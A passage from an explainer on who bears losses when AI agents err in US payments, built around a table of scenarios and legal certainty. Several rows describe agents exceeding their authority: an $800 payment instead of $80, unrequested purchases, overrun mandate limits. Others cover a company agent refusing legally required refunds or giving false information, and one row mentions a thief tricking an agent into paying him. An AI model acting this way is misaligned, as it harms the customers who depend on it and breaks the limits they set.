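The bill appears to have made no further progress by late November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and a senator will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, better records would mainly help establish what happened, and courts or lawmakers would still have to decide who pays.

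### Who pays today

The table gives the likely position in late 2026. The rows on bank transfers and credit cards apply to US consumers. Business accounts have less protection. If a bank follows an agreed and reasonable security procedure, it can usually hold the business to a payment that nobody there authorised.

| Who acted | What went wrong | Who probably pays | How certain this is |
|---|---|---|---|
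| Company's agent | It refused a refund that the law or the contract required | The company | High, though few customers will sue over $15 |
| Company's agent | It gave false information that the customer reasonably relied on | The company | Fairly high; *Moffatt* supports this but doesn't bind other courts |
| Company's agent | It made a wrong grant, and the customer honestly relied on it | Often the company | Moderate; it depends on what she did and where she lives |
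| Company's agent | It made a wrong grant because the customer lied | The customer, if the company can recover the money | High on the law, low on recovery |
| Customer's agent with her bank password | It paid $800 instead of $80 | The customer, unless the recipient returns the money | Disputed; Goodwin calls the rule largely settled, the Consumer Bankers Association doesn't |
| Customer's agent with her bank password | It made a transfer after she told the bank to stop accepting them | The bank | Fairly high |
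| A thief | He used a bank password stolen from the agent's maker | The bank, if she reports it in time | Fairly high, despite terms such as Citi's |
| A thief | He tricked the customer's agent into paying him from her bank account | The customer or the bank | Very uncertain |
| Customer's agent with her credit card | It bought something she hadn't asked for | The shop if her dispute succeeds, otherwise the customer | Uncertain; it depends on the goods and the agent's authority |
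| Customer's agent with a signed mandate | It exceeded the limits, and the shop accepted the payment anyway | The shop, the agent's maker or the customer | Uncertain; it depends on their contracts and the card network's rules |
| Both agents | They agreed to a dearer plan that the customer didn't want | The customer, unless she can cancel | Uncertain; the contract may be valid even though nobody read it |
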